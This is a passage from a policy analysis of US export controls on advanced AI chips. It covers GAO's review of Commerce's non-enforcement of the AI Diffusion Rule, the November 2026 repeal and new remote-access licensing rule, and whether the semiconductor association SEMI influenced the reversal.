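Commerce had argued that a court would not treat the press release as a final action. GAO replied that the courts' test for final action determines when a private party can sue, not what Congress can review. Commerce also argued that it was only exercising its enforcement discretion. GAO contrasted this with an Education Department policy that, for 12 months, spared student-loan borrowers the penalties for missed payments. Those borrowers still owed the money and the interest, whereas Commerce had set aside the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements altogether. GAO also took Commerce's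 promise of a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties" as evidence that the order was more than an internal matter.

The decision did not make BIS start enforcing the rule. Congress could have tried to overturn the non-enforcement order, but it would have needed the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The law firm Pillsbury thought an exporter that relied on the press release could still, in theory, face trouble later, because the AI Diffusion Rule was legally in effect and the government has five years to pursue a violation.

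Non-enforcement also caused confusion about an older control. Since November 2023, BIS had required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in the embargoed group, even if the company itself was elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different section of the EAR. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). If it did not, a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country might have been able to buy chips freely. BIS confirmed in guidance issued on May 31, 2026 that it did apply. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to the rollback, which had by then lasted more than a year.

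The law firm Covington told SEMI's members at a webinar on June 11, 2026, that the rule "has not been legally rescinded and remains part of the EAR" (ESD Alliance, 2026). The ESD Alliance, a SEMI group for chip design companies, hosted the webinar. SEMI's staff listed a replacement for the rule among the changes they expected.

### What BIS repealed and what it added

On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50), the text that ended the rule. BIS published it three days later, when it took effect. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) gives the citation as 91 Fed. Reg. 74970. The text removed the worldwide licence requirement, and BIS wrote that it "formally rescinds the regulations implementing the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule".

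BIS repealed nearly all of the rule, including, according to Morrison Foerster, the controls on model weights and several licence exceptions. It kept the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception, which is for companies that develop, make or store chips, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. That reach still gives foreign chipmakers a reason to avoid American tools, but a weaker one now that most destinations no longer require a licence.

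The November rule's main addition is a control on remote access, and most of the rule is unrelated to the repeal. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not buy.

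Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from the embargoed group. In Nvidia H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips

Data centres that share work over a network can count as one, so an operator can't escape the control by spreading a customer's work across several sites. Operators that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

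BIS made three other changes:

- It required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.
- It restored the licence requirements that had applied to certain groups of countries before the AI Diffusion Rule.
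- It tightened the January 2025 companion rule. Chip factories and packaging companies now have fewer ways to show that a chip is not a controlled AI chip when its designer comes from certain countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for AI, describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

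The timing had more to do with Nvidia than with the old rule. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had stepped down days earlier in a scandal that involved an associate at the Chinese company Megaspeed. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that the associate helped broker $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November rule the first policy response to the scandal. But BIS had been working on remote access for some time, and *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* (The Information) suggests that finishing that work could help the department answer its critics. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs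 the House committee, praised the new restrictions but did not mention the repeal.

### Commerce's reasons and SEMI's

In May 2025 Commerce gave its reasons for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule in a few sentences. They overlap only partly with what SEMI and its co-signers had written in the January 13 letter:

| Subject | SEMI and its co-signers | Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Unilateral controls could make it harder for companies to innovate | The rule "would have stifled American innovation" |
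| Complexity | Even careful rules have unintended consequences, especially for complex technology | Companies would have faced "burdensome new regulatory requirements" |
| Market share | Foreign competitors could take it | Not mentioned |
| Other countries | Export controls need coordination to be effective | The rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by making them "second-tier" |
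| Consultation | BIS had not consulted industry | Not mentioned |
| Change of government | The next administration would inherit mistakes it had no part in | The Biden administration had tried to "impose" its own policies |

The associations and Commerce agreed most clearly on innovation, which nearly every opponent of the rule brought up. Both also raised concerns about other countries, but different ones. The associations wanted other countries to join in American controls, while Commerce worried about offending the countries that the rule restricted. Commerce did not address the associations' central complaint, that BIS had consulted nobody.

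The law firm O'Melveny's account suggests that the lobbyists had more influence. It reports that BIS "identified industry concerns" about innovation and access to global markets. But in the press release, BIS neither attributed its reasons to industry nor mentioned market access.

### Did SEMI cause the reversal?

The change of president explains the rescission much better than the January letter does. Biden's officials issued both January rules despite receiving the letter, while Trump's officials heard much the same arguments and dropped one of the rules within four months. Kessler also presented the decision as a rejection of his predecessors' AI policies, which he called "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

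The fate of the companion rule also counts against the idea that SEMI was decisive. That rule probably mattered more to toolmakers than the AI Diffusion Rule did, yet Trump's officials kept its test for chip factories and later made it stricter. If they had been following SEMI's priorities, they would probably have started with that rule.

Several others were pressing for a change, some more specifically than SEMI. TechNet (2025), an association of technology companies, argued in a March 20, 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that countries such as India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had the money and the motive to build AI systems without American chips. It suggested letting countries have more computing power under security agreements between governments. It also wanted Washington to discourage other countries from using Chinese AI, and to keep the parts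 of the rule it liked, including the manufacturing exception.

Some of this resembles what BIS did. BIS warned companies about Huawei chips on the day it announced the rescission, and it kept the manufacturing exception in 2026. But TechNet had asked Commerce to review and improve the rule, not to abandon it.

Republican Representatives Rich McCormick and Scott Franklin went further on April 30, urging Lutnick in a letter to withdraw the "hastily prepared" rule or change it fundamentally (Office of Rep. McCormick, 2025). They complained that it was especially harsh on second-tier countries and feared that China would fill the gap, as it had in 5G networks. Of all these objections, theirs is the closest to Commerce's point about second-tier status.

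Such similarities are weak evidence of which association influenced officials, because lobbyists borrow arguments from one another. In March, TechNet complained that exporters would have to add up worldwide sales. Other associations had raised that objection in December, and BIS had since answered it with its dashboard. Since TechNet was still making it, the objection had clearly been passed around, and nobody could say which association an official got it from.

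Nvidia had far more money at stake than any toolmaker and had attacked the rule publicly in January. Morrison Foerster says the May announcement came "amid protests from industry and U.S. partners and allies". Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia the same day, at the start of a tour that included the United Arab Emirates. Both countries were in the middle group and wanted American chips. The timing suggests that diplomacy mattered, though the compliance date two days later would have forced a decision that week anyway.

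SEMI's leaders had met Commerce officials that April, but its account of the visit does not mention the rule. BIS did not name SEMI or any other association when it announced the rescission, though this proves little because officials seldom credit lobbyists in press releases. Notes from the April meetings or the department's internal memos on the decision would be much better evidence. Without them, the case for SEMI's influence is only that its views partly matched Commerce's. SEMI may have strengthened the industry's case somewhat, but Trump's officials would probably have dropped the rule anyway.

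### Did SEMI get what it wanted?

SEMI got the immediate result it wanted, since BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. It had much less success with the three requests in its standing policy: a chance to comment before controls take effect, coordination with other countries, and narrow restrictions.

SEMI did not get the chance it had wanted to comment before the November 2026 rule was issued. It was another interim final rule, and BIS again relied on the 2018 act's exemption from notice and comment, as Johnson reports. The rule took effect on the day of publication, with comments due by January 19, 2027. The Biden administration had given companies 120 days to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but the 2026 rule gave only some companies extra time, such as 90 days for existing data centres and a conditional 30 days for shipments already in transit.

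BIS also issued other rules without consulting the public first. In September 2025 it used an interim final rule to extend its restrictions to affiliates of certain blacklisted companies. It suspended that rule for a year in November 2025, and later extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites the same exemption from prior comment. Even the decision to stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which SEMI had every reason to like, was made without public consultation.

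Informal consultation may also have worsened. At the June 2026 webinar, SEMI's staff listed "Limited engagement with Technical Advisory Committees" as a trend in the executive branch. BIS had consulted one of these committees for its earlier chip rules. The staff added that members of Congress were considering budget proposals to restore the use of the committees.

Supplier countries did not agree on multilateral controls either. The remote-access control is a US measure that applies worldwide, and BIS wrote that countries that tolerate evasion might face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. There has been some cooperation through export control provisions in US trade agreements with individual partners, which SEMI mentions in its slides. But SEMI had recommended in 2020 that supplier countries agree on a control before any of them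 imposes it, and these provisions fall well short of that.

SEMI can claim more success in narrowing the controls. BIS replaced a worldwide licence requirement with requirements for particular countries and a particular use. But the exemption for American companies in the five new countries fits poorly with SEMI's description of itself as "country neutral". A Japanese or German cloud company building a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence for its chips, while an American competitor there may not.

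SEMI campaigned mainly on issues other than AI chips during this period. In December 2025 it advised Commerce on the American AI Exports Program, a government effort to help groups of companies sell complete packages of American AI technology abroad. SEMI asked the department to count chipmaking technology, older types of chip, and energy and environmental control systems as part of the package, which would make more of its members' products eligible for support. It also asked for financing and tax incentives, and wanted industry to run the groups. SEMI had access to the department, where its staff had discussed the programme directly with the officials in charge of it.

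The following March, SEMI brought 85 industry representatives to Washington, where they visited 120 congressional offices and met officials from BIS, the White House science office and the Office of the US Trade Representative. Transparency in export licensing was one of their five topics. In its strategy for 2026, SEMI again calls for "narrowly tailored, multilateral export controls". The strategy also covers tariffs, training, research incentives and subsidies for chip factories.

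SIA issued a statement on the November rule the day BIS released it, according to Targeted News Service. SEMI does not appear to have done so. It may still file a comment before the January deadline, since its export control committee meets every month and it describes regulatory comments as one of industry's most direct ways to reach the government.
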